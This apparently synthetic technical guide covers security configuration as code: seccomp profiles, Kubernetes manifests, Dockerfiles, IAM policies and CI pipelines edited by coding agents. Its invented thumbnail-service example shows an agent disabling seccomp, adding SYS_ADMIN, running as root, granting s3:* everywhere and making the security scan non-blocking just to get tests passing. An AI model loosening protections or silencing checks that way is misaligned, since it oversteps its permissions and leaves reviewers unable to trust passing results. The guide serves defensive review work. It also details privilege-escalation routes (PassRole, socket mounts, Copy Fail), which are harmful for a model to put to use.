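# Security configuration as code when AI agents edit it: seccomp profiles, IAM policies and container definitions

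## Security settings kept as files, and one example pull request

Security configuration as code means keeping a program's security settings in text files alongside its source code. These files control which requests the program may make of the operating system, which stored data it may read, and which checks a new version must pass before release. People wrote nearly all of these files until recently, but coding agents now write a growing share. A coding agent is an AI system, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor or Devin, that reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. An agent building a feature may edit the feature's code and its security settings together, and an edit that makes the feature work can remove a protection while every test still passes.

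### How a change gets into a project

Programmers keep a project's files, and each file's revision history, in a repository. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, compares a repository to a project's folder in its glossary. A commit is a saved change, with a record of who made it and when. A diff shows the lines that a change adds and removes. To propose adding a change to the main version of the project, its author opens a pull request, which others on the project discuss and then accept or reject. Accepting it merges the change.

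Software usually checks the change first. Continuous integration is the practice of building and testing a project automatically whenever someone commits to it. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists functional tests, style checks and security checks as examples, and the results appear in the pull request. Once all the checks pass, the change is ready for a colleague to review or ready to merge, according to GitHub. A text file in the repository defines the sequence of automated steps, called a pipeline. On GitHub, the same system can also deploy merged changes to production. A pull request shows the discussion, commits, check results and diff under separate tabs, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

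### Settings that administrators once typed in

Administrators used to set most protections by hand. They logged in to a server to change a firewall rule, or used a cloud provider's web console to give an account access to a database, and the setting existed only on that server or in that console. Infrastructure as code replaced much of this work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) describes it as versioned configurations that tools such as Terraform, Ansible and CloudFormation use to set up computing resources automatically and repeatably. These resources include servers, networks and storage, as well as identities and access policies.

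Containers moved more settings into files. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in partial isolation from the rest of the machine. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so the isolation depends on restrictions that the kernel enforces. A Dockerfile lists the steps for building a container's contents. A manifest for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, sets how the container runs. One field of the manifest selects a seccomp profile, a list of rules specifying which system calls a process may make. A system call is a request from a program to the Linux kernel, for instance to open a file. An IAM (identity and access management) policy plays a similar role for cloud resources, specifying which identity may perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. All of these,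 along with pipeline files, are security files because their content determines what software may do or reach.

When a team keeps such settings in a repository, Git, the program that tracks versions, can show who last changed any line and when. The team can then trace an odd permission to the pull request that introduced it and open another to revert it. Colleagues can read a new firewall rule before it takes effect. If the team loses a server, it can apply the same files to a new one to restore the same restrictions, without relying on anyone's memory of what they clicked.

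The drawback is that whoever can propose a change to a feature can also propose a change to the feature's limits. AWS's help page *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* still describes the older arrangement, in which a user named Mateo is denied access and has to ask his administrator to update his policies. If the policy is a file in the repository, Mateo or an agent working for him can write the change, though someone still has to accept it. Barrak and colleagues point out that each infrastructure pull request is both a proposed change and a decision about whether to accept it, and that such a change, unlike an ordinary code edit, can open a network path or grant a permission once a tool applies it. In their GitHub sample, infrastructure pull requests with traces of an agent rose from under 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026.

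Some pull requests change only infrastructure files, while mixed pull requests also change application code. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call the mixed kind "dual-scope" in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. Mixed pull requests arise because a new feature often needs a new pipeline step, container setting or cloud resource before it can run anywhere except on its author's machine.

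### The thumbnail service

In this invented example, a company runs a thumbnail service in a container. The service reads users' images from cloud storage, shrinks them and writes the small versions back. It has become slow, so a programmer asks a coding agent to add a profiling endpoint, a web address that engineers can call to record which parts of the program use the most processor time and save the results to cloud storage.

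The agent writes the endpoint and a test for it. The project's tests start the service in a test cluster with the repository's manifest and IAM policy, so the real restrictions apply. The first run fails with "Operation not permitted" because profiling relies on the `perf_event_open` system call, which the seccomp profile does not allow. The agent loosens the container settings and runs the tests again. The profiler now works, but saving the results fails with "AccessDenied" because the service may read and write only under `thumbs/images/` and the endpoint writes to `thumbs/profiles/`. The agent then edits the IAM policy.

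The agent's pull request changes fourteen files. Ten contain the endpoint, its tests and some documentation, and the other four are security files.

| Security file | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes manifest | seccomp profile `RuntimeDefault` | seccomp profile `Unconfined`, and the added capability `SYS_ADMIN` |
| Dockerfile | a `USER` line that selects a non-root user | no `USER` line |
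| IAM policy | `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` on `thumbs/images/*` | `s3:*` on every resource |
| Pipeline file | a failed security scan fails the run | the scan step continues on error |

All tests pass.

In the manifest, `RuntimeDefault` selects the default seccomp profile of the software that starts the containers, while a container set to `Unconfined` runs, in Kubernetes's words, "without any seccomp restrictions". Linux divides the powers of root, the all-powerful user account, into separate privileges called capabilities, and `SYS_ADMIN` is an unusually broad one. Without the `USER` line, the container's program runs as root by default. The pattern `s3:*` covers every action in S3, Amazon's storage service, including deletion. Willison's *Skipping a GitHub Actions step without failing* explains that if a pipeline step with `continue-on-error: true` fails, the remaining steps still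 run and the overall run counts as a success.

The story is close to what engineers meet in practice. The default profile in Docker, whose software builds and runs containers, blocks the `perf_event_open` call because it could leak a lot of information about the host machine. Docker recommends against changing that profile. Goldfuss's *Enabling `perf` in Kubernetes with Docker’s default seccomp profile* describes the same failure when an engineer tries to profile a program inside a Kubernetes container. The tool prints "Operation not permitted", and Goldfuss fixes this by adding `SYS_ADMIN` to the manifest. She tells readers to remove the setting when they have finished, whereas the invented agent's edit is permanent.

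Narrower edits exist for both refusals. Goldfuss leaves the default seccomp profile in place, which suggests that a container with `SYS_ADMIN` doesn't need the switch to `Unconfined`. On Linux 5.8 or later, even `SYS_ADMIN` is more than the job needs, because van Stijn (2022) changed Docker's default profile to let a container with the smaller capability `PERFMON` make the call. For the storage refusal, the error message gives almost everything needed to write the fix. The sample messages in AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* include the refused action and the exact object. One more line in the policy, allowing `s3:PutObject` on `thumbs/profiles/*`, would have been enough.

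Most real mixed pull requests change fewer infrastructure files than this example. Soualhi and Suleiman examined merged pull requests by agents from June and July 2025 in two datasets. The median mixed pull request changed two infrastructure files in one dataset and one in the other. When only one changed, it was usually a pipeline file (74.1% of cases in one dataset and 65.9% in the other). This example combines four loosened security files for teaching purposes, but a reviewer would more often see one of these edits alone.

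### What counts as a weakening change

A weakening change is an edit that makes the configuration permit at least one action it did not permit before. If P(c) is the set of actions that a configuration c permits, an edit from *old* to *new* is a weakening change when P(new) contains an action that is not in P(old).

The definition applies regardless of intention or need. Allowing `s3:PutObject` on `thumbs/profiles/*` is also a weakening change, although the feature cannot save its results without it. The term means only that an edit adds a permission, and somebody should decide whether that permission is worth having. The edit to `s3:*` grants the one permission the endpoint needs, but it also allows the endpoint to delete any object in any of the company's buckets (S3's top-level folders), unless another policy forbids that.

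Tightening one setting doesn't cancel out loosening another. If a policy loses ten permissions and gains one, the one it gains may matter more than the ten it loses. The size of a diff doesn't indicate its effect on security either, since changing `RuntimeDefault` to `Unconfined` replaces only one word.

The pipeline edit fits the definition less obviously because it permits a merge rather than giving the thumbnail service new powers. On GitHub, a team can require a check to pass before anyone can merge a change. If the thumbnail team has done this for its pipeline, the edit lets people merge changes that fail the scan, which they couldn't do before.

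### Why functional tests miss it

A functional test exercises a feature and checks the outcome, for example by calling the profiling endpoint and then looking for a saved profile. It fails if the configuration blocks any action the test needs. Let T be the set of all actions that a project's functional tests need. As far as permissions are concerned, the tests pass whenever T is a subset of P(c).

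If an edit only adds permissions, P(old) lies inside P(new), so if T was inside P(old), it is also inside P(new). Adding permissions therefore can never make a test of this kind fail. It can only turn failures into passes, as it did in the thumbnail service, where T included two actions that the old settings refused. The tests would have given the same result for a policy with one extra line as they did for `s3:*`.

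So a programmer or agent learns within minutes that a restriction is too tight, because something breaks. One that is too loose can go unnoticed for years, because everything works until an attacker or a bug uses the excess permissions.

Many functional tests are even less informative, because they run on a build machine, outside the container and without the service's cloud identity. Neither the seccomp profile nor the IAM policy applies there, so the results are the same whatever those files contain.

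To detect a weakening, a test has to attempt a forbidden action and pass only if the action is refused. Single tests like this are easy to write. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* shows that the command `unshare`, which gives a process its own separate view of parts of the system, fails with "Operation not permitted" in a standard Docker container but succeeds in one started with seccomp switched off. A test that ran `unshare` and passed only on that error would have failed on the thumbnail pull request, as would a test that tried to read an object outside `thumbs/images/` and passed only on "AccessDenied".

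Tests of refusal are hard to make complete, because a team needs a separate test for each forbidden action it cares about and has to think of the action beforehand. By Docker's count, its default profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The storage policy is harder to cover because it allows two actions on one folder and forbids everything else, including any action on objects that nobody has created yet. Programmers write tests for the features people request, and people don't request restrictions such as preventing the thumbnail service from deleting the billing archive. Tests of refusal are also usually kept in the same repository as everything else, where they are open to the same edits.

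Continuous integration can include security checks as well as functional tests, and the thumbnail pipeline had one in its scan step. After the fourth edit, the scan's findings could no longer fail the run. Soualhi and Suleiman use the term "circular verification failure" for the general problem that a passing result gives no independent assurance when a pull request alters the workflow that validates it. The reviewer of the thumbnail change sees a sensible description of a profiling endpoint, fourteen changed files, and a pipeline run that passes whether or not the scan found anything.

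## How edits to seccomp profiles and container definitions weaken isolation

Two of the four loosened files in the thumbnail pull request, the manifest and the Dockerfile, determine how much of the machine's kernel the container can reach. Containers on a machine share that kernel, so an attacker who takes it over controls them all. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that one still has to break out of the virtual machine.

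Linux restricts a process in several ways at once. Namespaces give it a private view of resources that the whole machine shares, such as the list of running processes, the network interfaces or the mounted file systems. Capabilities determine which of root's powers it has. Mandatory access control, through a kernel module such as AppArmor or SELinux, limits which files, sockets and other objects the process can access, using rules that the process's own user cannot change. The seccomp filter acts before the others and determines whether a system call runs at all.

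These restrictions overlap. The `mount` call, which attaches a file system, fails in an ordinary Docker container because the default seccomp profile blocks it, but the kernel would also refuse it from a process without the `SYS_ADMIN` capability. Docker's published table of blocked calls lists thirteen that also require `SYS_ADMIN`. The table lists no capability requirement for some other calls, including the three for io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing. Docker blocks these three because attackers can exploit flaws in io_uring to break out of containers, and an edit that removes the seccomp filter exposes them all.

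The overlap also helps when the container software itself has a flaw. Docker (2025) reported fixes in version 28.5.2 for three flaws in runc, the program that starts containers, each of which allowed a full breakout. A flaw that Docker (2026) fixed in version 29.6.1 let a crafted build request switch off seccomp and AppArmor for the container doing the build, but capability limits still applied. That container would have had less protection left if a team had already granted it extra capabilities.

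### What happens when a program makes a system call

To open a socket, one end of a network connection, a program puts the number of the `socket` call and up to six arguments into the processor's registers and passes control to the kernel. The kernel then runs the seccomp filter, a small program that the container software attached to the process when it started. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture and the raw arguments, compares them with its rules and returns an action.

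If the action is to allow the call, the kernel then runs its ordinary checks, including capability checks, and performs the call if they pass. If the action is an error, the kernel skips the call and returns an error number, which the program usually prints as a message such as "Operation not permitted". A kill action ends the process or the thread. `SCMP_ACT_LOG`, one of several rarer actions that Kubernetes lists, has a misleading name because it logs the call and then allows it, so it permits exactly as much as an allow rule.

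A process cannot remove its seccomp filter, and every process it starts inherits the filter, so the restriction remains if an attacker takes over the program. But the filter can compare only the values in the registers. If an argument is a pointer, the filter cannot read the data it points to. This limitation caused serious problems for Docker in May 2026.

### A five-call profile and three ways to loosen it

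The profile below names five system calls. A real program would need more, but a full profile has the same structure.

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 1,
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["read", "write", "exit_group"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    },
    {
      "names": ["socket"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [
        { "index": 0, "value": 38, "op": "SCMP_CMP_NE" }
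      ]
    },
    {
      "names": ["perf_event_open"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "includes": { "caps": ["CAP_PERFMON"] }
    }
  ]
}
```

Any call that matches no rule gets the default action, which here is to return error 1 ("Operation not permitted"). The profile is therefore an allowlist, like Docker's own. The first rule allows three calls with any arguments. The second allows `socket` unless its first argument is 38, the number of the AF_ALG address family, through which programs use the kernel's encryption code. (`NE` means "not equal", and the index starts from zero.) The last rule allows `perf_event_open`, which the thumbnail profiler needs, only if the container has the `PERFMON` capability.

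The `includes` condition is part of Docker's own profile format. According to the Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev, this format extends the standard one with conditions on the kernel version, the architecture and the container's capabilities. Docker resolves these conditions when it generates the final profile, so the kernel gets a plain list of rules. Kubernetes reads custom profiles in the standard format, so anyone who copies Docker's file into a cluster should first resolve the conditions by hand.

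In a container without `PERFMON`, this profile permits `read`, `write` and `exit_group` with any arguments, and `socket` for every address family except 38. Each row of the table starts from the original profile.

| Edit | What the diff shows | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Add `io_uring_setup` to the first list | one added name | that call, with any arguments |
| Delete `args` from the `socket` rule | removed lines only | `socket` for family 38 |
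| Change `defaultAction` to `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW` | one replaced word | every system call, with any arguments |

Adding a system call to the allowed list is the easiest of these edits to notice, but its effect depends on the kernel's other checks. A process without the `SYS_ADMIN` capability still can't mount anything if `mount` is added, whereas adding `io_uring_setup` gives it a working call.

Deleting the argument condition is harder to spot, because the list of allowed syscall names stays the same and the profile gets shorter. A reviewer who associates removed lines with removed permissions would think the edit tightens the profile when it actually loosens it.

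Changing the default action to `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW` makes the file's other rules redundant, because each one allows something the default now allows anyway. A `socket` call for family 38 doesn't match the second rule, so it falls through to the default and succeeds. Setting the default to `SCMP_ACT_LOG` has the same effect. An engineer might do that temporarily to find out which calls a program needs, and no test would fail if they forgot to change it back.

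The default action also determines what deleting a rule does. Emily (2026), a contributor to an open-source security mailing list, posted a rule that returns an error when a program calls `socket` or `socketpair` with address family 38. In a profile that allows calls by default, deleting Emily's rule permits those calls again, whereas deleting an allow rule from the five-call profile forbids what that rule allowed. A diff may not show the default action, because it is usually at the top of the file and a full profile runs to hundreds of lines.

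Bare numbers also make a profile harder to review. In Emily's rule, 38 is an address family, but in a sample profile from Kubernetes's documentation, it is the error code for a call that does not exist. Changing only an error code doesn't weaken isolation, because the call still fails. The change can also fix a broken program, since many programs try an older method when the kernel reports that a newer call does not exist.

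An edit to the manifest can also loosen the filter without changing the profile. If the manifest adds `PERFMON`, Docker includes the last rule when it creates the container, and `perf_event_open` becomes available. Anyone comparing the old and new sets of permitted calls, by hand or with a tool, has to read the profile together with the container's capabilities.

### Docker's default profile and the flaw called Copy Fail

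Few teams write a seccomp profile from scratch, so the default profile matters most in practice. It allows some system calls unconditionally and others only under certain conditions. Events in 2026 showed how much a single condition on a call's arguments can matter.

On April 29, 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Copy Fail, present in Linux kernels since about 2017. As *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) explains, a process that could open an AF_ALG socket could alter the page cache, the copy of file contents that the kernel holds in memory. All containers on a machine share this cache, so the altered contents could reach the host and other containers that used the same files. The attack required no special capability, only an AF_ALG socket, which Docker's default profile allowed.

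The argument condition on `socket` already excluded one address family, and Docker's engineers added AF_ALG. The condition did not cover `socketcall`, an older call that bundles all socket operations under one number and passes the real arguments in memory, where a seccomp filter cannot read them. Version 29.4.2, released on May 1, therefore blocked `socketcall` completely. Many 32-bit programs then lost their network connections, including the game server tool SteamCMD and some programs that run under Wine.

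Five days later, version 29.4.3 lifted the block on `socketcall`, kept the condition on `socket`, and added AppArmor and SELinux rules against AF_ALG. Those modules check a request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. The SELinux rule works only if an administrator has turned on SELinux support in Docker, which is off by default. On a machine with neither module, programs can still reach AF_ALG through `socketcall`. As Docker says, the real remedy is a patched kernel.

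In its release notes for 29.4.2, Docker (2026) gave a warning that applies directly to the thumbnail example: users whose programs broke should not run containers with `seccomp=unconfined`. Docker offered a narrower profile that reopened only `socketcall`, but recommended it only for containers that needed it and said they could still be vulnerable to the flaw. Either option would have got a broken program running, but `seccomp=unconfined` disabled the whole filter.

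The profile kept changing after that. In September, version 29.8.0 used AppArmor and SELinux to stop containers from reaching the host's virtual machines through `socketcall`. In November, version 29.10.0 blocked a group of obsolete socket families. The table in Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as denied, although version 29.4.3 removed that denial according to the release notes, so the installed version's profile source is a better reference.

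A team that uses the default profile receives such changes when it upgrades Docker, but one that copied the profile into its repository in 2025 to add a single call still allows AF_ALG, because its copy predates Copy Fail. Custom profiles can be narrower than the default, but someone has to maintain them. A pull request that switches from the default to a custom copy may permit more than the one call it was meant to add.

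### When the seccomp line is missing

The Kubernetes field that selects a seccomp profile accepts three values. `RuntimeDefault` applies the container runtime's own profile, which, according to Kubernetes, can differ between runtimes and between versions of the same runtime. `Localhost` applies a named profile from the disk of the node, the cluster machine that runs the container. If the node has no file of that name, the container fails to start. The agent chose the third value, `Unconfined`.

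With `Localhost`, the manifest refers to the profile only by file name, so someone can rewrite the profile without changing the manifest. The nodes may also lack the latest reviewed profile because nobody has copied it from the repository since the last edit.

A Pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together, and a manifest can set a seccomp profile for the whole Pod, for individual containers, or for both. A container's own profile takes precedence, and a container without one inherits the Pod's. If neither has a profile, the result depends on the node. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* explains that the cluster falls back to `Unconfined` unless an administrator has configured it otherwise. With the `seccompDefault` option switched on, Kubernetes uses `RuntimeDefault` instead.

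| Pod's value | Container's value | Filter in force |
|---|---|---|
| `RuntimeDefault` | absent | the default profile |
| `RuntimeDefault` | `Unconfined` | none |
| absent | absent | none, unless the node has `seccompDefault` on |
| `RuntimeDefault` | `RuntimeDefault`, with `privileged: true` | none |

The second row shows how an edit further down the file can cancel a protective line that the diff doesn't change. The third shows why deleting a setting is risky. If the thumbnail agent had deleted the `RuntimeDefault` setting instead of replacing it with `Unconfined`, the result on many clusters would have been the same, but without the word "Unconfined" that a reviewer or a text search might catch.

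Plain Docker does the opposite and applies the default profile to a container started without any seccomp option. A programmer or coding agent that expects Kubernetes to do the same may therefore treat the line as redundant and delete it.

### The other settings in a container definition

The bottom row of the table covers privileged mode, the broadest single setting in a manifest. With `privileged: true`, a container receives every capability and access to the machine's devices, and Kubernetes always runs it without a seccomp filter. If the manifest also sets `RuntimeDefault`, that setting has no effect. Some software, such as a storage driver that manages disks for the whole node, has a good reason to use privileged mode, but a service that shrinks images does not.

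Capabilities allow finer control. A container starts with a small set chosen by the runtime, and the manifest can add or drop individual ones. Each addition lifts a check in the kernel, and in Docker's profile some additions also allow more system calls. An older copy of the profile's source on Code Climate has a rule that depends on `SYS_ADMIN`. In what appears to be another copy, on Rust Digger, the corresponding rule lists at least nineteen calls, including `mount`, `perf_event_open` and `bpf`, which loads small programs into the kernel. After Linux gained new calls for changing mounts and disk quotas, a commit that van Stijn signed off added them to the `SYS_ADMIN` group. A manifest that includes `SYS_ADMIN` can therefore permit more calls after an upgrade, without any edit in the repository.

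Adding the `SYS_ADMIN` capability to a container makes the seccomp filter allow calls such as `mount` and also satisfies the kernel's own capability check for them. Adding `PERFMON` makes the filter allow one more call, `perf_event_open`.

Unless a user namespace maps it to a different ID, root in a container has the same user ID, 0, as root on the host. It still lacks most of the host root's capabilities, but it can change any ordinary file in the container and often host files mounted there. It also receives any capability added to the container immediately. A non-root process normally does not, because Linux drops added capabilities when such a process starts a program, unless the program's file carries the capability.

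If an agent deletes the `USER` line from a Dockerfile, the container runs as the base image's user, which is usually root. If the manifest sets `runAsNonRoot: true`, Kubernetes refuses to start a container that would run as root, so the deletion causes a visible failure. The agent would then have to edit the manifest as well to get the container running as root.

A manifest can also switch off individual namespaces. `hostPID: true` lets the container see every process on the node. `hostNetwork: true` lets it use the node's network interfaces and reach services that listen only on the node's local address. `hostIPC: true` exposes memory that programs on the node use to communicate. Debugging tools and network plugins need some of these options, but in an ordinary web service they are often left over from an attempt to fix a connection problem.

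A `hostPath` mount weakens the separation between file systems by placing a directory of the node inside the container. The possible damage depends on the directory and on whether the container can write to it. The most dangerous mount is the socket that programs use to control Docker or containerd, another program that runs containers. A process that can reach this socket can create a container with any settings, including privileged mode, which amounts to control of the node. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, since it still accepts requests. Read-only mounts do help protect ordinary directories, but they have failed too. Docker 29.10.1 fixed a flaw that let a container make such a mount writable while someone was copying files into the container.

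The setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting another program. Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, carry a mark that makes them run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, and this setting makes the kernel ignore that mark. Without the line, escalation is possible. According to the Kubernetes documentation, escalation is always possible for privileged containers and those with `SYS_ADMIN`, so adding that capability also weakens this protection.

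According to Docker, the most direct way for an ordinary user to become root through the Copy Fail vulnerability is to corrupt a setuid program. Setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` should keep an attacker from becoming root this way inside the container, but it would not have stopped them from altering files that other containers read.

A read-only root file system, set with `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true`, keeps a process from changing the program files in its own container. An attacker then has fewer places to store tools, though any writable volume remains available. Teams give up this protection for convenience more often than any other, because many programs expect to write temporary files. Mounting an empty directory where the program writes these files makes only that path writable, while deleting the setting makes the whole file system writable. A read-only root file system would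 have done little against Copy Fail, because the flaw changed the cached copy of a file in memory and not the file on disk.

### The Pod Security Standards as a yardstick

The Kubernetes Pod Security Standards define three levels for judging such settings. Privileged has no restrictions and is meant for trusted system software. Baseline forbids settings known to give a container control over its node, but lets most ordinary workloads run unchanged. Restricted also requires several protections. A cluster can enforce a level by rejecting incoming workloads that don't meet it.

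| Setting | If the manifest omits it | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | off | must be off | must be off |
| Host namespaces | separate | must be separate | must be separate |
| `hostPath` mounts | none | forbidden | forbidden |
| Added capabilities | the runtime's usual set | only from a short list | drop all, may add back only `NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| Seccomp profile | often none | may be absent, may not be `Unconfined` | `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` |
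| User | the image's, usually root | no rule | must be non-root |
| Privilege escalation | possible | no rule | must be off |
| Root file system | writable | no rule | no rule |

Edits in the top four rows weaken isolation by adding something, such as a privileged flag or a mount, while those in the bottom four can do so by deleting a line. Capabilities belong partly to both groups, since deleting an instruction to drop them restores the runtime's default set. People reading a diff tend to concentrate on what is new. Baseline similarly rejects a manifest that sets seccomp to `Unconfined` but accepts one with no seccomp field, although both containers run without a filter on a node without `seccompDefault`.

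None of the three levels in the Kubernetes Pod Security Standards checks the Dockerfile. The Restricted level requires `runAsNonRoot: true` in the manifest, so Kubernetes refuses to start a container that would run as root because its Dockerfile lacks a `USER` line. Baseline has no equivalent protection. No level requires a read-only root file system, so a team that relies on one has to check for it separately.

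### A narrower fix for the thumbnail profiler

By these standards the agent's manifest fails Baseline twice, once for `Unconfined` and once for `SYS_ADMIN`. Deleting the `USER` line breaks no Baseline rule, but it makes the added capability effective. A non-root service would normally have started without `SYS_ADMIN` in effect, even if the manifest added it. Running as root, the service has the capability from the start, and because the seccomp filter is also gone, it can make all thirteen calls that Docker's profile and the `SYS_ADMIN` check would otherwise have blocked. The switch to `Unconfined` also allows the io_uring calls and others unrelated to profiling.

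Only one of the blocked calls was necessary. The Linux kernel's *Perf events and tool security* documentation recommends `PERFMON` alone for this purpose. The kernel still accepts `SYS_ADMIN` to support older programs, but the documentation discourages it. `PERFMON` is sufficient from Linux 5.9 onwards, while earlier kernels also checked whether the process had permission to inspect its target.

`PERFMON` still grants more access than the thumbnail service needs, since the service only has to measure itself. A process with this capability bypasses the kernel's limits on the scope of measurement, so it can observe other programs on the node. Some kinds of measurement also capture the contents of registers or of a program's memory.

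The rules for capabilities offer a way to get closer to that. Docker opens its filter according to the capabilities on the container's list, whether or not the process ends up holding them, and containerd's profile has a similar rule. The manifest can therefore list `PERFMON` while the service runs as a non-root user with privilege escalation off:

```yaml
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
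  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
    add: ["PERFMON"]
```

The filter should then let `perf_event_open` through, while the kernel treats the service as an ordinary unprivileged process. The node's `perf_event_paranoid` setting determines what such a process may measure. At level 2, according to Linux kernel documentation, it can measure only the time that individual processes spend running outside the kernel. Level 1 adds time spent in the kernel, and level 0 covers the whole system. Some Linux distributions add a stricter level that blocks all unprivileged profiling, and the call would still fail at that level.

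This combination follows from the documented rules, but container runtimes differ in how they grant capabilities, so a team should test it on its own nodes. The Dockerfile keeps its `USER` line, preferably with a numeric user ID, because Kubernetes cannot confirm from a name alone that a user isn't root.

If the service needs more than level 2 allows, the team can attach `PERFMON` to the profiling tool's file, as the kernel documentation describes, so that only this program receives the capability. This works only if privilege escalation stays enabled. The team can instead use a custom profile that allows `perf_event_open` without any capability. This keeps the service unprivileged, but the team has to maintain its own copy of the profile. For occasional investigations, an engineer can attach a temporary container with its own settings to the running Pod without changing the service's manifest.

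Baseline's list of allowed capabilities does not include `PERFMON`, so a cluster that enforces Baseline would reject the narrow manifest as well as the agent's. The team would need an exemption for the service, even though its only unusual requirement is a profiler.

Profiling the program may not require the `perf_event_open` system call. The programmer asked which parts of the program use the most processor time, and many languages have profilers that measure this from inside the program. Go's standard profiler, for example, uses a timer to interrupt the program at regular intervals and records which function is running. It gives less detail about the kernel and the hardware than `perf_event_open`, but it runs under the default seccomp profile as a non-root user. An endpoint built on such a profiler would need no changes to the manifest or the Dockerfile, only the missing permission to save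 its results in cloud storage.

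## How edits to IAM policies and pipeline permissions widen access

Strict container settings don't limit what the thumbnail service can do in cloud storage. S3 runs on Amazon's machines, so the container's kernel handles only a network connection. AWS alone allows or denies each request, based on IAM policies that include the one the agent loosened.

### How AWS decides a request

Each request to AWS comes from a principal, usually a user or a role, and specifies an action, such as `s3:PutObject`, and a resource, such as an object in a bucket. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS first authenticates the principal, although S3 and a few other services accept some anonymous requests. It then gathers the details of the request, such as the caller's network address. Advanced Web's *AWS IAM deep dive* recommends thinking of a request as a list of attributes and each policy statement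 as a filter on that list. A statement's effect (Allow or Deny) applies only if its actions, resources and any conditions all match the request.

AWS refuses a request if any applicable statement is a Deny, even if other statements allow it. AWS calls this an explicit deny in *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*. If no statement applies, AWS also refuses the request, which is an implicit deny. A request r is in P(c), the set of actions that configuration c permits, when at least one Allow matches r and no Deny does. The order of the statements makes no difference.

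The statements can come from both identity-based policies, which attach to a user or role, and resource-based policies, which attach to the resource the principal wants to access, such as a bucket. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* explains that AWS looks for at least one Allow across both kinds, so an edit to a bucket's policy can give the thumbnail service access without changing the service's own policy. Administrators can also limit what these policies grant through controls such as permissions boundaries and organisation-wide denies.

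IAM denies requests by default, and no policy edit can change that, whereas a seccomp profile can allow system calls by default with `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW`. An edit widens access only if it makes an Allow statement match more requests or a Deny statement match fewer. Deleting a Deny statement, or adding a condition to one, can therefore permit requests that AWS used to refuse.

### Permission policies and trust policies

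A role is an identity that a person, program or AWS service takes on using temporary credentials. Its permission policy sets what the role may do, and its trust policy sets who may take it on.

The template in AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot*, an announcement of a tool that generates policies, contains a trust policy and a permission policy. The trust policy allows Lambda, AWS's service for running small functions on demand, to perform `sts:AssumeRole`. The permission policy lets the role write to a bucket, encrypt with a key and write logs. Within one account, an Allow in either the principal's policy or the resource's policy is enough for most resources, but a role's trust policy must itself allow the principal. An edit to the trust policy can therefore give all of a role's permissions to a new principal without any change to the permission policy.

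### Edits that widen access

| Edit | Example | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard action | `s3:PutObject` becomes `s3:*` | every S3 action on the same resources |
| Wildcard resource | one folder becomes `*` | the same actions on every bucket and object |
| Removed condition | `kms:ViaService` disappears from an Allow | direct calls to the encryption service, not only calls through S3 |
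| Broader trusted principal | one AWS service becomes the whole account | other identities in the account can take on the role |
| `NotAction` in an Allow | a list of actions becomes "all except `iam:*`" | nearly every action in every other service |
| Right to change permissions | `iam:PutRolePolicy` on the role itself | whatever the role then grants itself |

An IAM policy statement allows every valid combination of its actions and resources, so wildcards in both fields multiply the access it grants. An action wildcard also grants more access over time without an edit. AWS added 1,760 API operations in 2025, and a role with `s3:*` gets permission for any new S3 action on the day it appears.

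`NotAction` matches every action except those it lists. In an Allow statement, it grants everything outside the list, so shortening the list widens access. In a Deny statement, AWS refuses everything outside the list, so lengthening the list widens access. A reviewer has to read the effect and the element together to tell whether an edit widens or narrows access.

Some permissions let an identity obtain others. A role with `iam:PutRolePolicy` on itself can give itself a new policy that allows every action. With `iam:AttachRolePolicy` it can attach AWS's ready-made administrator policy, and with `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` on another role it can rewrite that role's trust policy so that it can assume the role. A diff that adds just one of these actions can give the identity full control of the account unless an outer limit prevents it.

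`iam:PassRole` widens access less directly. Someone who creates a Lambda function chooses the role it runs under, and AWS checks that the creator may pass that role. If a service can create and run functions and pass any role, and the account has an administrator role that trusts Lambda, an intruder in the service can create a function under that role and run any code with administrator permissions. Restricting `iam:PassRole` to one named role prevents this. An agent can resolve an "AccessDenied" error for `iam:PassRole` by entering either the name of the role it needs or an asterisk, which allows every role.

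### The thumbnail service's policy

The original statement allows two actions on one folder. AWS identifies resources by Amazon Resource Names (ARNs), and `thumbs` in this ARN is the bucket.

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::thumbs/images/*"
}
```

The agent replaced it with this one:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
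  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The narrow fix keeps the original statement and adds another:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::thumbs/profiles/*"
}
```

The new permission needs its own statement. If the agent had added the `profiles` folder to the original statement's resources, the service could also have read saved profiles, which the endpoint never does.

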